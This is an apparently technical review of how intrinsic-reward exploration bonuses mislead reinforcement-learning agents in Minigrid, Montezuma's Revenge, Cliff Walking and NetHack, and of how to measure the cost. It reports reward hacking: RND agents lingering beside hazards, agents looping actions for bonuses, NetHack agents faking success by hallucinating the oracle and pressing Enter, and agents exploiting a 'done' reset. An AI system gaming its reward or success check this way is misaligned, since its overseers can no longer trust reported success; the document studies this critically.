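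In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) added a ball to a Minigrid MultiRoom level with seven rooms of size 4. The ball took a random colour whenever the agent used a particular action. The ICM agent did worse with the ball than without it, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel report that the agent was drawn to the ball because it could not predict the next colour. An agent with a count bonus needed more training than it had without the ball, which they think was because the changing colour created more rare observations. The agent with the RIDE bonus coped with the ball.

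ICM's embedding should discard changes that the agent doesn't control, but it probably keeps this ball's colour. The colour changes only when the agent uses one action, so a new colour helps the inverse model predict which action the agent took. Training the inverse model therefore tends to preserve the colour in the embedding, and the forward model then has to predict something random.

The same argument may also apply to RIDE, which learns its embedding in the same way. Raileanu and Rocktäschel argue that RIDE ignores unpredictable things because nothing in its training makes the embedding encode what the agent can't influence. But the agent does influence this ball, so a change of colour should count as impact. RIDE's episodic count may protect it. Minigrid has six colours, so an agent standing still beside the ball sees at most six different views. After 120 steps it has seen each of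 them about 20 times, and the bonus for another change of colour has fallen to 1/√20, or 22%, of its initial value. A ball with unlimited colours would be a harder test.

Other methods changed what earns the bonus. RND predicts features of the current observation instead of the next one, so a screen that flips between a few images soon becomes familiar. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Le and colleagues that rewards how novel a surprise is. Lidayan and colleagues rewrote the curiosity bonus so that part of it rewards improvements in the forward model, which a random screen cannot keep producing. With this bonus, their agent learned to collect the task reward at position 7.

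Without a TV, ICM's effects in Minigrid are milder and less consistent. In Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' FourRooms runs, the ICM agents spent much of their time in the first room and its neighbours and seldom found the room with the goal. They did better by the end, but their route was less settled than the no-bonus baseline's. In RedBlueDoors, the ICM agents walked diagonally from the start to the red door, then to the blue one, the clearest route any of the bonuses produced.

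An ICM agent can also get stuck because its bonus gives too little direction. In a MultiRoom level with twelve rooms of size 10, Raileanu and Rocktäschel's ICM and RND agents were still in the first two rooms after 100 million steps. The ICM bonus averaged 0.0082 for opening a door, the one action that leads to a new room, compared with 0.0074 for turning and 0.0086 for moving forward. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that the bonuses had faded so far that the agents could no longer distinguish the actions that led somewhere new. This differs from the noisy TV problem, where the bonus fails to fade.

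### RND and "dancing with skulls"

RND agents can also be distracted. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a screen showing an endless series of new images could keep an RND agent watching forever. The agent could also neglect new events between familiar-looking states, because RND computes the reward for each observation separately.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly hazards and very few rewards, Burda and colleagues saw a different problem, which they called "dancing with skulls". Their RND agents placed themselves next to the hazards. According to Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, the agents did this to get the intrinsic reward for such rare situations.

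RND's formula makes this plausible. Encounters with a skull tend to be short because the agent dies, so the predictor trains on few of these scenes and its error stays high. An agent that learns to survive beside a skull can keep earning intrinsic reward until that error falls. DoorKey and FourRooms contain nothing that can kill the agent, so this particular behaviour can't occur there.

### Count bonuses and detours

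Agents with a count bonus can keep taking detours after they have learned the way to the goal. In the 8×8 DoorKey layout that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mapped, the best route runs two tiles to the right, down to the key, across to the door and on to the goal. The trained agents approached the key from the right, from above or, most often, from the left, which takes one extra tile. They also still visited the edges of the map.

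Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the visits to the edges may be reward hacking, but the bonus cannot be the only cause. The baseline agent, trained without the bonus, also sometimes walked near the edges to fetch the key, and sometimes moved up before approaching it.

The intrinsic reward does give the agent a reason to leave its usual route. With this level's coefficient of 1, the agent can gain more by visiting a tile off that route than it loses by taking an extra step near the goal, even after thousands of visits.

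In the Empty level, where the coefficient was 0.01, the trained count agents used several routes, including an occasional one through the middle of the room. The bonus is a less likely explanation here, because almost from the start a detour loses more task reward than it gains in bonus. Unfinished learning would be enough to produce the variation, since many routes across an empty room are equally long and differ only in how often the agent has to turn. The baseline varied its route as well.

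The same habit was useful in FourRooms. Only the count bonus got agents to leave the first room early in training. By the end, these agents took a mostly direct path to the goal but still did some searching inside the rooms, which is not necessarily a fault because the goal moves between episodes. In RedBlueDoors, the count agents at first spent too much time in the room on the right. They later learned to open both doors but still explored the middle room, even though a trained agent has little left to find there.

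Kayal and colleagues' maps show that the count agents covered every level more evenly than the other agents. In DoorKey, the count agents also often returned to the area around the key. The position maps can't show whether they were collecting bonuses there or practising a step that the task requires.

### Entropy, dithering and the blue door

In Minigrid, acting at random disrupts an agent's route unusually little because many of the actions do nothing. In front of an empty tile, an agent that carries nothing can pick up, drop, toggle or signal "done" without changing the world. Suppose it moves forward half the time and splits the rest equally among these four actions. Its policy then has an entropy of about 1.39 nats, or 71% of the maximum, yet it still travels in a straight line at half speed. An agent rewarded for entropy can therefore follow a good route while wasting steps on actions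 that do nothing. Kayal and colleagues advise against entropy bonuses in grid levels with many unused actions.

In the FourRooms and RedBlueDoors maps, the entropy agents either explored places they didn't need to visit or stayed within one region. Random movement covers ground slowly, which can cause both behaviours. An agent may try everything it can do in the first room and run out of time before it leaves.

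Kayal and colleagues also cite Han and Sung's argument that entropy bonuses can create a feedback loop. The agent heads for states where its policy is already random, gathers most of its experience there and neglects states where its policy is more certain. In DoorKey, the agent might come to neglect the tile in front of the locked door. Once it has the key, only one action is useful there, so an agent that has learned this gets little entropy bonus on that tile.

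Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' entropy agents also stayed mostly in the first room of FourRooms early in training. By the end, they moved towards the goal more directly but still searched the rooms too much. Unfinished learning is again the more likely cause, because the bonus's coefficient was only 0.00001, too small to make so much searching the best policy unless the training code enlarges the bonus.

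Agents trained with an entropy bonus took some of the most direct routes on easier levels. In Empty, they followed the top wall nearly every time, though they sometimes turned down one column too early. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps refine a policy once the agent often reaches the goal, but can leave the agent stagnating when it still has a lot to explore.

In RedBlueDoors, the entropy agents went efficiently to the red door and then to the right side of the room, but appeared to ignore the blue door. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to avoid the blue door because they associated it with high entropy, since opening it brings a high reward if the red door is open and nothing otherwise.

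This explanation doesn't fit the formula well. The bonus depends on how random the agent's own choices are, not on how uncertain the outcome is, and high entropy should attract the agent. More simply, the agent may have learned to avoid the blue door before it had ever succeeded, because opening that door first ends the episode with no task reward and no further bonus. It may then have kept avoiding the blue door even after it learned to open the red one, when it should have opened the blue one next. No experiment supports either explanation.

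### Skills that stay in corners

A DIAYN agent can make its skills easy to tell apart with very little exploration. If each of its ten skills takes it to a different recognizable place and keeps it there, the discriminator can identify the skill at every step, and the bonus stays close to its maximum of 2.3. Exploring further doesn't raise the bonus, and passing through places that other skills also use lowers it.

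Consistent with this, Kayal and colleagues found that their DIAYN agents often concentrated on corners or other regions with easily distinguished states. They suspect that the skills didn't reach enough different targets, such as the key, the door and the goal, to be useful later. They hypothesize that the cause is DIAYN's objective, which doesn't require broad coverage of the level and can give more reward for familiar, recognizable states than for new ones.

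The environment also affects how much DIAYN agents explore. In the bare Empty room, where most views look alike, they covered few of the possible observations. In DoorKey, FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, they reached more distinct tiles and observations than agents with other bonuses, which surprised Kayal and colleagues. This high coverage is compatible with the time they spent in corners, because a tile counts as covered after a single visit during training.

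The maps show which behaviour earns the bonus, but not whether agents would give up the task for it, because these agents learned their skills without any task reward. If the two rewards were added together, a constant bonus could make it better for an agent never to finish the task. With γ = 0.99, this would happen to an agent whose skill is always recognizable once the bonus coefficient exceeded about 0.0044.

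### Going back and forth for impact

RIDE's episodic count is there to stop an agent from doing and undoing the same action for the bonus.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel saw this happen when they removed the count from RIDE. In the twelve-room level, the agent without the count visited at most about ten different states per episode at every stage of training they measured, while the full agent increased to about 100. After training, the agent without the count went back and forth between two states, while the full agent visited each state once on its way to the goal. On easier levels, the agent without the count could still learn the task, but it needed more training. They credit a small entropy term in the training objective, which sometimes got the agent out of its loop if it also found the task reward.

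RIDE's episodic visit count reduces the total bonus for 100 steps of moving between two states to about a quarter of what it would be without the count. The bonus falls gradually, so an agent may still gain from a few repetitions. In the twelve-room level, the trained RIDE agent received an average bonus of 0.0116 for opening a door and 0.0032 for moving forward. If shutting a door changes the features as much as opening it does, repeatedly opening and shutting it would earn more than entering a new tile until the agent had seen each of the two views about 13 times in that episode. The trained agents didn't do this, perhaps because finishing sooner earns a larger task reward.

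RIDE might also lead an agent to cause changes that work against the task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this in Dynamic Obstacles, a Minigrid level where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. They expected that chasing the obstacles would earn a large bonus, but the agent learned to avoid them. However, the agent is penalized 1 point for a collision in this level, and the episode ends. In most Minigrid levels a pointless change only wastes time, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when it is free to play with a door or a box. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave the problem of distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work.

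### A faked success in NetHack

In the examples so far, the agent neglects the task or does it inefficiently. In NetHack, a game about exploring a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters, an agent with an exploration bonus collected the task reward without doing the task.

The bonus came from a language model's opinions. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave the model Llama 2 pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and asked it which it preferred. They then trained a reward model r on the answers. It gives each message a score, and the probability that message a is preferred to message b is

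e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

When a message's score is above a threshold, the agent receives that score as a bonus. As in RIDE, the bonus shrinks as the count of that message within the episode grows.

In one task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Agents trained on the sum of the bonus and this reward succeeded in about 30% of episodes, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that the agents almost never went beyond the first level.

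The agents had learned to hallucinate the oracle. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. While a character is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agents stood beside a monster without attacking it until it appeared as the oracle. The reward function checks only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent, so this counted as success.

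quiet_NaN, a reader who commented on the team's account of the result on the forum LessWrong, doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would have to spend about 137 turns beside one for a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner's character would probably die first. One of the paper's lead authors looked into it and found that the agents were also using the Enter key. Pressing it changes the hallucinated creatures without letting any game time pass, so the agent can press it until the oracle appears and the monster never gets a chance to attack.

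Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to misaligned behaviour when added together. Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick, and agents trained on the bonus alone played cautiously, gained experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the bonus giving the agents new abilities, which they could then use to exploit the task reward. The agents found the trick through trial and error, not from the language model, which only compared messages.

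This differs from a noisy TV or a detour because the agents did earn more extrinsic reward. The check for success was flawed, and the bonus made the agents skilled enough to exploit it. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the bonus by rewording the instructions to the language model, without much altering their meaning, the resulting agents went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. They compared only two wordings on this task, so it is hard to say how common either outcome would be.

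In DoorKey and FourRooms, the agent has to be on the goal square and gets no reward for a misleading view of it, so hallucination has no direct counterpart there. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a stricter check in NetHack that counted a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents with the language-model bonus still performed well, though they succeeded less often than under the original check.

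## How much does the misalignment cost in controlled gridworld experiments?

A conflicting bonus may make an agent take a longer route to the goal, need more training to reach it, or never learn the task. Researchers measure this loss by comparing the same agent trained with and without the bonus. The results depend heavily on how they set the bonus. Forbes et al. chose settings that should bring it into conflict with the task, so their experiments indicate how much a badly set bonus can reduce performance. Kayal et al. and Villalobos-Arias et al. looked for coefficients that gave high returns, and found bonuses that helped on some levels and hurt on others.

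### Longer routes in DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues trained agents in the 8×8 DoorKey for 10 million steps with the episodic count bonus α/n. The agents learned with PPO and had a recurrent layer in their network. The experiments used the three pairs of α and γ for which waiting near the goal is never worthwhile, worthwhile on tiles visited once or twice, and worthwhile on tiles visited up to three times, respectively.

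The study compared the agents by the number of steps per episode. It describes a reward of 1 for success, however long the agent takes, so an agent that lingers on every tile gets the same undiscounted return as one that goes straight to the goal.

Besides the no-bonus baseline, Forbes and colleagues trained agents on converted versions of the bonus. One conversion, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), adds each bonus to the reward as usual and subtracts it a fixed number of steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first, so the bonuses cancel out. They prove that the conversion is optimality-preserving, meaning the best policies for the task stay the best. With a delay of ten steps, the average episode lengths at the end of training were as follows:

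| α | γ | No bonus | Plain bonus | Bonus converted by GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 634.8 (not learned) | 60.5 | 37.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 634.8 (not learned) | 62.0 | 38.0 |

The GRM figures are for a version that also subtracts the average bonus from each individual bonus. Without that subtraction, the agents needed between 37.4 and 37.6 steps in all three settings.

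With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent trained with the plain bonus took a route 1.4 steps, or about 4%, longer than the baseline's. It also needed about half as many training steps, 1.46 million instead of 2.95 million, which seems worth the longer route.

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the agent with the plain bonus took 60.5 steps, 63% more than the 37.1 taken by the agent with the converted one. Under Minigrid's documented reward, which falls by 0.9/640 per step, this would lower the return only from about 0.948 to 0.915. The loss in discounted return is larger, about 11%, because 0.995^37.1 is 0.83 and 0.995^60.5 is 0.74. A chart of undiscounted returns could therefore make an agent look nearly perfect when it wastes more than a third of its steps.

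The plain-bonus agent also learned more slowly in this setting. Forbes and colleagues measure training time until an agent's average episode length first drops below its final average. The plain-bonus agent therefore had an easier target, 60.5 steps per episode compared with 37.1 for the GRM agent, but it still needed 2.88 million training steps, while the GRM agent needed only 1.50 million.

The changed optimum allows well over the 23 extra steps the agent took. If an agent gains by wasting two steps on each new tile, it could waste about 40 on a route of twenty tiles, so this agent may have learned only part of the behaviour. Its episodes also varied more in length than the GRM agent's, with a standard deviation of 27.5 steps compared with 13.1, although both faced the same kinds of layout.

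At γ = 0.995, the agent with no bonus did far worse than the agents with the plain or converted bonus. It averaged 634.8 steps against a limit of 640, so it reached the goal in perhaps one or two episodes out of a hundred. The plain bonus was therefore a great help, and its drawback is visible only in comparison with the converted bonus.

### Discounting, luck and the sixteen processes

Both α and γ change between the first setting and the second, so either or both could have caused the rise from 37.3 to 60.5 steps. In an earlier version of the work, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) attributed the longer episodes to the higher γ, which they thought made the level harder to learn. The later GRM results are evidence against this explanation, because those agents needed about 37 steps at either value of γ.

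The second and third settings are the only pair that differ in α alone. Raising α from 0.02 to 0.025 added 1.5 steps to the plain-bonus agent's episodes and more than doubled its training time, to 6.07 million steps.

Unfinished learning may account for some of the delay, since a bonus can evidently slow an agent down for a long time without changing the optimum. Another optimality-preserving conversion subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the episode, so its agent could gain nothing overall by waiting. After 10 million training steps, that agent still took about 52 steps in both settings with the higher γ, about 15 more than the GRM agents.

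The results may also be partly due to chance. Forbes and colleagues report the standard deviation among 16 parallel processes, but these were probably copies of the environment that supplied experience to one agent, not 16 independent agents. PPO usually gathers its data this way. Kayal and colleagues and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues both use 16 copies and run each for 128 steps between updates, the same interval at which Forbes and colleagues recorded performance.

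If so, each figure in the table describes a single trained agent. The significance tests that Forbes and colleagues report can then show that two trained agents behave differently, but not that retraining would produce the same ranking. The earlier version of the work doesn't provide a second round of training either, since its DoorKey figures for the four kinds of agent it covers match those in the table.

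The baseline's failure at γ = 0.995 may be bad luck. It probably comes from a single run, since the average of 634.8 steps is the same at both values of α, which has no effect on an agent without a bonus. On the same level with γ = 0.99, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' baseline failed in two of its ten runs. The gap between the plain and converted bonuses is better supported, because it appears at two values of α and in GRM agents both with and without the adjustment for the average.

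### Slower learning in Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues also added a bonus to Cliff Walking, a classic small gridworld task outside Minigrid that doesn't need one. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right one, and all the tiles between them are a cliff. Falling off gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives +100, and any other step gives −1. The best route follows the edge of the cliff, takes 13 steps and earns a total reward of 88. The extrinsic reward isn't sparse, since the agent gets feedback on every step.

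The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action on each tile. With probability ε the agent acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Forbes and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first 180 episodes and trained ten agents of each kind for 5,000 episodes.

The agents found the best route in about 500 episodes without a bonus, but needed about 4,000 to earn similar returns with an RND bonus. In final tests without random actions, the no-bonus agents consistently took 13 steps, while the RND agents took more on average.

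This cost comes from a bonus that Forbes and colleagues deliberately made distracting. They multiplied it by 1,000 and slowed the predictor's learning so that the bonus would not fade. In the earlier version of their paper, they write that the result should not count against RND, because nobody should expect it to help in such a small environment. In the later version, they call the slow learning a textbook case of the noisy TV problem, but the comparison is loose because the grid contains nothing random.

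The figure of about 4,000 episodes also depends on Forbes and colleagues' use of returns during training, when the agents still acted at random a tenth of the time. On the best route, an agent spends eleven steps next to the cliff, with a 2.5% chance at each step of moving into it by accident. It therefore falls in about a quarter of its training episodes, and an agent on a longer, safer route can earn more. The RND agents' routes may therefore not have been equally good when their training returns caught up.

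In the earlier version, the RND agents never reached the goal. They trained for only 4,000 episodes, and ε took 2,250 episodes to fall to 0.1, so they acted largely at random for much longer than the later agents. The later agents' returns were only just catching up after 4,000 episodes, so the two results may differ less than they appear to.

Forbes and colleagues also widened the grid to 50 columns so that random actions would seldom find the goal and a bonus might be useful, but two versions of their paper report conflicting results. In the earlier version, no kind of agent settled on a stable policy in 10,000 episodes, and the RND agents never got past the 42nd column. In the later version, all kinds of agent learned the task, and the RND agents needed at most about one step more than the best ones. Both versions report the same number of episodes, ε schedule and RND settings. Until someone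 explains the difference, the wider grid is poor evidence of how much the bonus harms performance.

### How soon agents find the reward

Kayal and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to ordinary use. They trained PPO agents with a count, ICM, entropy or DIAYN bonus, or no bonus, on four levels. Each run lasted 40 million environment steps and was repeated with five random seeds. They took the count and ICM coefficients from Andres and colleagues' study. For entropy and DIAYN, they tried four values each and kept the one with the highest return. Each bonus had the same coefficient on every level: 0.005 for counts, 0.05 for ICM and 0.0005 for entropy.

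They recorded when each agent received its first, second and third extrinsic rewards. The averages below, in thousands of frames, are for the first and third rewards of agents that observe the usual codes for the seven-by-seven view.

| Level | No bonus | Count | ICM | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty 16×16 | 15 / 28 | 18 / 32 | 9 / 18 | 17 / 27 |
| DoorKey 16×16 | 1,242 / 3,187 | 496 / 783 | 1,089 / 1,684 | 595 / 3,301 |
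| RedBlueDoors | 13 / 27 | 13 / 34 | 38 / 162 | 9 / 24 |
| FourRooms | 25 / 150 | 15 / 52 | 89 / 275 | 2,479 / 6,875 |

The count bonus did the agents almost no harm on the easy levels and saved them a lot of time on the hard one. In the 16×16 DoorKey, they collected their third reward about four times as fast as the baseline. They also reached the maximum return in the fewest frames on all four levels. By the calculation for waiting next to the goal, the coefficient was small enough that the bonus never made up for what an agent lost by wasting a step there.

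ICM delayed the third reward by 125,000 to 135,000 frames on RedBlueDoors and FourRooms. On RedBlueDoors, the delay was several times as long as the baseline took to reach its third reward. In both environments, however, it was only about 0.3% of the training run, and Kayal and colleagues describe the ICM agents as solving the levels consistently.

The entropy bonus was more harmful. On FourRooms, its agents took an average of 2.5 million frames to reach the goal for the first time, almost a hundred times as many as the baseline. One bad run accounts for nearly all of that average. The standard deviation over the five runs is 5.5 million frames, close to the largest value possible with that average, which implies that one agent took about 12 million frames and the others about 20,000 each. The time taken to reach the third reward is stronger evidence against the bonus. It averages 6.9 million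 frames with a standard deviation of 5.1 million, too small for a single slow run to explain the high average. Several agents must have reached the goal early and then taken millions of frames to reach it again.

In DoorKey, the entropy agents also found the first reward in half the baseline's time but did not reach the third any sooner. Kayal and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages varied actions without helping the agent return to a rewarding state. PPO needs repeated successes to learn which actions led to the reward, so an agent that succeeds once and doesn't return gains little from it.

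On RedBlueDoors, the entropy agents collected three rewards sooner than all other agents, with or without a bonus, but in some runs they failed to learn the level in 40 million frames. Kayal and colleagues attribute these failures to the bonus, which they say kept the policy too random when a more deterministic one would do. The bonus is unlikely to have changed which policy is best, because with β = 0.0005 even a completely random action earns a bonus of less than 0.001, about a tenth of the reward lost by wasting a step near the goal. The agents in the failed runs seem not to have finished learning by the end of training.

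### When the agent learns for the bonus first

The misalignment hurts DIAYN agents differently, because they learned from the skill bonus alone before they received any extrinsic reward. This pretraining was meant to give an agent ten practised skills so that it would learn the task faster than one that started from scratch.

Agents trained first on an intrinsic bonus usually learned the task more slowly. Once the second stage of training began, the DIAYN agents needed about a million frames to find the goal in the Empty room, compared with 15,000 for the untrained baseline. On RedBlueDoors they needed 3 million, compared with 13,000. Their average return was also lower than the baseline's, so starting with behavior learned for the bonus was worse than starting from scratch.

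FourRooms was an exception. During the skill stage, the agents came across the goal after about 2,000 frames on average, sooner than any other kind of agent. Sending agents to ten different places is a reasonable way to search a set of similar rooms.

Kayal and colleagues first tried adding the DIAYN bonus to the extrinsic reward, but dropped the idea when the agents did poorly. They attribute this to an imbalance between making skills recognizable and earning the task reward. They list a DIAYN coefficient of 0.01, which is more than twice the threshold above which never finishing is the best strategy for an agent with a perfectly recognizable skill. If they used that value in the combined runs, the bonus may well have changed which policy was optimal.

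### Learning from images

Kayal and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that saw 56×56-pixel colour images instead of tile codes, and some bonuses delayed the first reward much more than before. In an 8×8 DoorKey, the ICM agents needed about 445,000 frames to find the first reward, 14 times as many as the baseline. In the Empty room, they needed nine times as many. The count bonus, which works on compressed images, tripled the time to the first reward in DoorKey.

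The bonuses had become worse measures of novelty, although the levels and tasks were no more deceptive than before. Images contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to the task, and Kayal and colleagues argue that the bonuses could not tell a new situation from a mere change in pixels. The count, ICM and DIAYN agents struggled on every level except Empty, and their policies stayed highly random throughout training.

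The entropy bonus did better than the other bonuses, since it needs no measure of novelty. Its agents found the first DoorKey reward slightly sooner than the baseline, and their returns on DoorKey and FourRooms were a little higher than the count agents'. But Kayal and colleagues reused the coefficients from the runs with tile codes, and a new search might have reduced the harm from the other bonuses.

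### Returns and failed runs after tuning for each level

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues built on this design, using the same four levels plus the 8×8 DoorKey. They trained ten agents for each combination instead of five and left out DIAYN because of its poor results. They tuned β by hand for every bonus on every level, choosing from values between 1 and 0.000001. Except for the 16×16 DoorKey, they wanted levels that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that there would be baseline behaviour to compare with.

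| Level | No bonus | Count | ICM | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | Failed in 2 of 10 runs | Learned soonest | Learned sooner than baseline | Failed in 2 of 10 runs |
| Empty 16×16 | Learned | Slightly sooner | No sooner | Slightly sooner, but unstable late in training |
| FourRooms | Highest return of the four | Slightly lower return | Lower return | Lower return |
| RedBlueDoors | Failed in 2 of 10 runs | Learned in all 10 | Learned in all 10 | Settled on a poor policy |
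| DoorKey 16×16 | Never learned | Learned in 4 of 10 runs | Never learned | Never learned |

On the 8×8 DoorKey, the two failed runs pulled the baseline's average return down to 0.78, while a successful agent earned about 0.95. No failures were reported for the count agents there or on RedBlueDoors, so over the two levels the baseline failed in 4 of its 20 runs and the count agents in none of theirs. If four failures were scattered at random over the 40 runs, all four would occur in baseline runs about 5% of the time. The count bonus probably makes learning more reliable, but ten runs of each method per level are too few to be sure.

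Every plain bonus lowered the return on FourRooms, and the agents with bonuses visited only about as much of the grid as the baseline did. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

In Kayal and colleagues' experiment, the count bonus had the opposite effect and helped agents find the goal on FourRooms faster. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, since Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used a coefficient for this level that was nominally 200 times as large as Kayal and colleagues'. At that size, a detour can gain more in bonus than it loses in task reward, even after thousands of visits.

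The loss may also have been temporary. FourRooms returns in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' runs were unstable and stayed near 0.6, whereas Kayal and colleagues' agents reached about 0.9. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that Kayal's team may have trained each agent on a single layout. But Kayal and colleagues describe FourRooms as procedurally generated and mention fixed layouts only for their maps of where agents went. Kayal's team also ran training for much longer, which could explain the difference.

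### How long did the agents train?

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give three different lengths for their training runs: 20.48 million frames, or 1,000 rounds of data collection, in the description of the design; 10 million in the discussion of possible weaknesses; and 2 million in the comparison with Kayal and colleagues, where they list the other team's runs at 40 million. Their listed settings give 16 environments × 128 frames × 1,000 rounds, or 2.048 million frames. The runs were therefore probably about 2 million frames long, and the 20.48 million figure looks like a misplaced decimal point.

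The results for the 16×16 DoorKey are consistent with runs of 2 million frames. Kayal and colleagues' count agents had found the reward three times, on average, by 783,000 frames, while their baseline needed 3.2 million. In 2 million frames, a typical baseline agent would have found the reward once or twice, too seldom to learn much from it. Kayal and colleagues' ICM agents did learn this level in the longer runs, so all ten ICM agents here probably failed because they had too little time. More training might not have helped the baseline, however, since it also struggled on this level over 40 million frames.

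The shorter training run also limits how far the count bonus can have faded. In the 8×8 DoorKey, waiting next to the goal increases the total reward until a state has been visited about 8,400 times, and two million frames, spread evenly, can give only about 240 states that many visits. If the code didn't rescale the bonus, the summed reward still favoured detours in much of the level when training stopped. The count agents still did well there.

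### Did the bonuses bring agents nearer the best policy?

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonuses mostly led to policies closer to the best one, and that the side effects may be less harmful than the literature suggests. In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, they say more cautiously that bonuses raised early rewards and changed how the agents played.

The stronger conclusion rests partly on heatmaps, from which the researchers judged by eye whether an agent's path resembled the best route. Their numerical measure, policy divergence, compares an agent with the baseline, so it cannot show how close either is to the best policy.

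Stopping after a short training run also favours the bonuses. An agent that finds the goal early has more time to improve its route, even if the bonus limits how good that route can become. The baseline starts improving later, but nothing in its reward discourages the shortest route, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect that it would reach the best policy with longer training. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a bonus often leaves an agent with a better policy after limited training, but it is much weaker evidence about which agent would be better in the end.

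The tuning also favours the bonuses, since each could be fitted to the level and values that did obvious harm were avoided. On RedBlueDoors, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose 0.000001, the smallest value in their range, for both ICM and entropy, which suggests that larger bonuses did worse.

With that coefficient, the ICM agents learned RedBlueDoors in all ten runs, while the entropy agents settled on a poor policy. Unless the training code scales up such small intrinsic rewards, the ICM agents were practically a second baseline, and the difference between their ten successes and the first baseline's eight indicates how much the results vary by chance.

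A researcher who applies a bonus to a new level starts without a tuned coefficient, and finding one takes many training runs. Kayal and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, since they kept one coefficient for each bonus throughout. The count bonus worked well on all four levels as long as the agents observed tile codes. The entropy bonus, at a single setting, was harmless in the Empty room but delayed several agents by millions of frames in FourRooms.

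## Which measurements of behaviour would reveal the misalignment?

Researchers mostly compare agents by their extrinsic return, which wasted steps barely lower in some Minigrid levels. On the 8×8 DoorKey, Forbes and colleagues' agent took 60.5 steps per episode with the plain bonus and 37.1 with the bonus converted by GRM. This difference lowers Minigrid's return by only 0.03 because the level allows 640 steps. On a seven-room MultiRoom level with a limit of 140, the same 23 extra steps would lower the return by 0.15, which is easy to see on a learning curve.

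The average return also doesn't distinguish slow successes from failures. An agent that takes 37.1 steps whenever it succeeds but fails one episode in 29 has about the same average return as an agent that always succeeds in 60.5 steps. Average episode length has the same problem, because a failed episode counts as 640 steps, so one failure in 26 raises the average from 37 to about 60. To tell the two agents apart, one has to record the success rate and the length of successful episodes separately. In Forbes and colleagues' results, the averages do reflect slow successes, because the researchers treated an agent as converged only if none of its episodes ran out of time in the last 1,000 records.

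### Tiles, actions and entropy

Position coverage is the share of the board's tiles that the agent has visited. Kayal and colleagues count every tile visited since training began, so their figure never falls, even if the agent later walks straight to the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues restart the count in each round of data collection, so their figure can reveal late exploration. On Empty, their agents with a plain bonus covered more of the room than the baseline, mostly late in training, when they had already learned a good route. The shortest route there crosses 27 of the 196 floor tiles, or 14%. Coverage well above that at the end of training means the agent is still trying other routes.

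Coverage is less useful on levels with a new layout in every episode. A round of data collection has 2,048 steps, enough for about 55 DoorKey episodes of 37 steps. Together, the routes through 55 layouts will cross much of the board, even if each route is direct. On RedBlueDoors, coverage was very similar for all methods, although the entropy agents had settled on a policy that ignored the blue door. It would be better to count the different tiles the agent visits within one episode and divide by the number on the shortest route.

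Tile counts also don't show what an agent does while it stands on a tile. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) recorded agents' actions in MultiRoom levels with two, three, four and six rooms, with 50 runs per method. They compared ICM with a version that keeps its networks but doesn't use prediction error as the bonus. The new bonus measures how strongly an experience affects the parts of the forward model that are still changing in a consistent direction. The ICM agents turned more and moved forward less on all four levels, and the difference didn't shrink with training.

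With six rooms, the ICM agents spent the great majority of their steps turning. A random agent turns on only two steps in seven, so these agents had learned to turn. Blad and colleagues explain that a turn reveals tiles that were not in the previous observation, and the forward model can't predict these tiles however long it trains. In the two-room level, where exploration is easy, the ICM agents ended with slightly lower returns than the baseline. Blad and colleagues conclude that the bonus pulled the policy away from the extrinsic optimum. The extra turning fits this, but those runs lasted only 300,000 steps, so unfinished learning could also explain the lower returns.

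Counts of suspicious actions can mislead unless they are compared with a random agent's. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO agents on the 8×8 DoorKey with a bonus for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open or close a door. In some runs, the otherwise useless "done" action reset all three needs, so the agent could collect the bonus without doing anything else. Only 2 of 80 agents with this reset learned the level, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

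All 80 agents with the reset used it more than five times per episode, which met Metoyer's definition of a "tamper-looper". But a random agent would press "done" about 91 times in 640 steps. As a share of all steps, the median rate ranged from 6% to 27% across the four settings, compared with 14% for a random agent. Metoyer also labelled agents as farming the bonus if they repeated rewarded events, such as picking up the key, more than five times per episode. Agents that had no bonus and had failed to learn also crossed that threshold, with a median of 5.69 pick-ups.

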